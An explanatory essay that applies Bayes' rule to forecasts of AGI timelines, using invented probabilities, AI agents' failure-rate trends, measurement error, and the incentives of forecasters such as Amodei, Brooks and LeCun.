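Bayes' rule gives a way to work out what evidence is worth. Suppose that AGI is either less than ten years away ("near") or at least thirty ("far"), ignoring everything in between to keep the arithmetic simple. Then

odds of "near" after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if near) / P(evidence if far).

If the evidence is about equally likely either way, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column assumes a starting probability of 50%.

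| Evidence | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if AGI is far | Chance that AGI is near, after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most software has bugs | 98% | 99% | 49.7% |
| Agents' failure rate on a fixed set of jobs halves in a year | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| It does not halve | 40% | 80% | 33% |

Software was full of bugs in 2000, and it would have been whether AGI was ten years away or a hundred. Another story about a crashed payroll system should therefore change almost nobody's forecast. The trend in AI agents' failure rate is more useful evidence because we would expect a different trend if AGI were near than if it were far, so it can move a forecast in either direction.

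Measurement errors weaken the evidence. Suppose researchers have a one-in-five chance of getting the answer wrong, whether or not the failure rate halved. They would then report a halving with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% if AGI is near, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% if it is far. Their report would raise a 50% probability that AGI is near to 64%, instead of the 75% it would reach without measurement error. This matters for the longest time horizons, which METR can measure only very roughly.

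OpenAI's figures give an idea of the real trend. Between March and October 2026, its agents' failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77% to 54%. Over a full year, the same rate of decline would cut failures by about 46%. But the set of tasks was not fixed, and the researchers who chose them may have picked harder ones as the agents improved, or learned to pick ones that suited the agents.

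People can also disagree about the probabilities in the table. Ege Erdil, who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how much work AI can take over, might expect failures on benchmark tasks to halve even if AGI is decades away. For him the fraction would be close to 1, so the same result would barely change his forecast. Persuading him would take evidence that his view makes unlikely, such as agents replacing large numbers of office workers.

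Lanier claimed that software had failed to improve while hardware became vastly faster, which is a better argument than the mere existence of bugs. If people had to write AGI by hand, decades of stagnation would have been good evidence that it was far away. That stagnation became much weaker evidence once developers could train models instead.

### Who gains from a forecast?

The same reasoning applies to financial incentives. Anthropic benefits when investors and customers believe that AI is improving quickly. If Amodei would predict powerful AI within two years whether or not he had good reason to expect it, his prediction alone is very weak evidence. Cherny runs the product he was praising when he said "pretty much 100%".

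Sceptics have interests too. Rodney Brooks founded Robust AI, which makes warehouse robots and reprints his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) on its website. His criticism of humanoid robots is also criticism of companies that compete with his for investment. In his summer review he complained that Waymo's cars need remote helpers and added that his company's robots "just work". Yann LeCun, who argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI, has founded a billion-dollar laboratory to develop an alternative. Programmers have salaries and professional pride at stake, and Karpathy admitted that handing over the coding "hurts the ego a bit".

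None of this makes their arguments wrong. Brooks was right about the million taxis, and AI did end up writing nearly all of Anthropic's code. Readers can check an argument or a measurement regardless of who offers it. Incentives matter most when a speaker's claim rests on private knowledge, as Amodei's did when he described Anthropic's code to Benioff. Redwood Research said it would trust a precise figure in one of Anthropic's official model reports much more than an offhand remark from Anthropic's chief executive.

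Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight. Karpathy contradicted what he had told a large audience three months earlier. The AI Futures Project reported that events were moving at 65% of the speed its famous scenario had predicted, and Brooks, after fifty years in AI, admitted that he had not anticipated language models.
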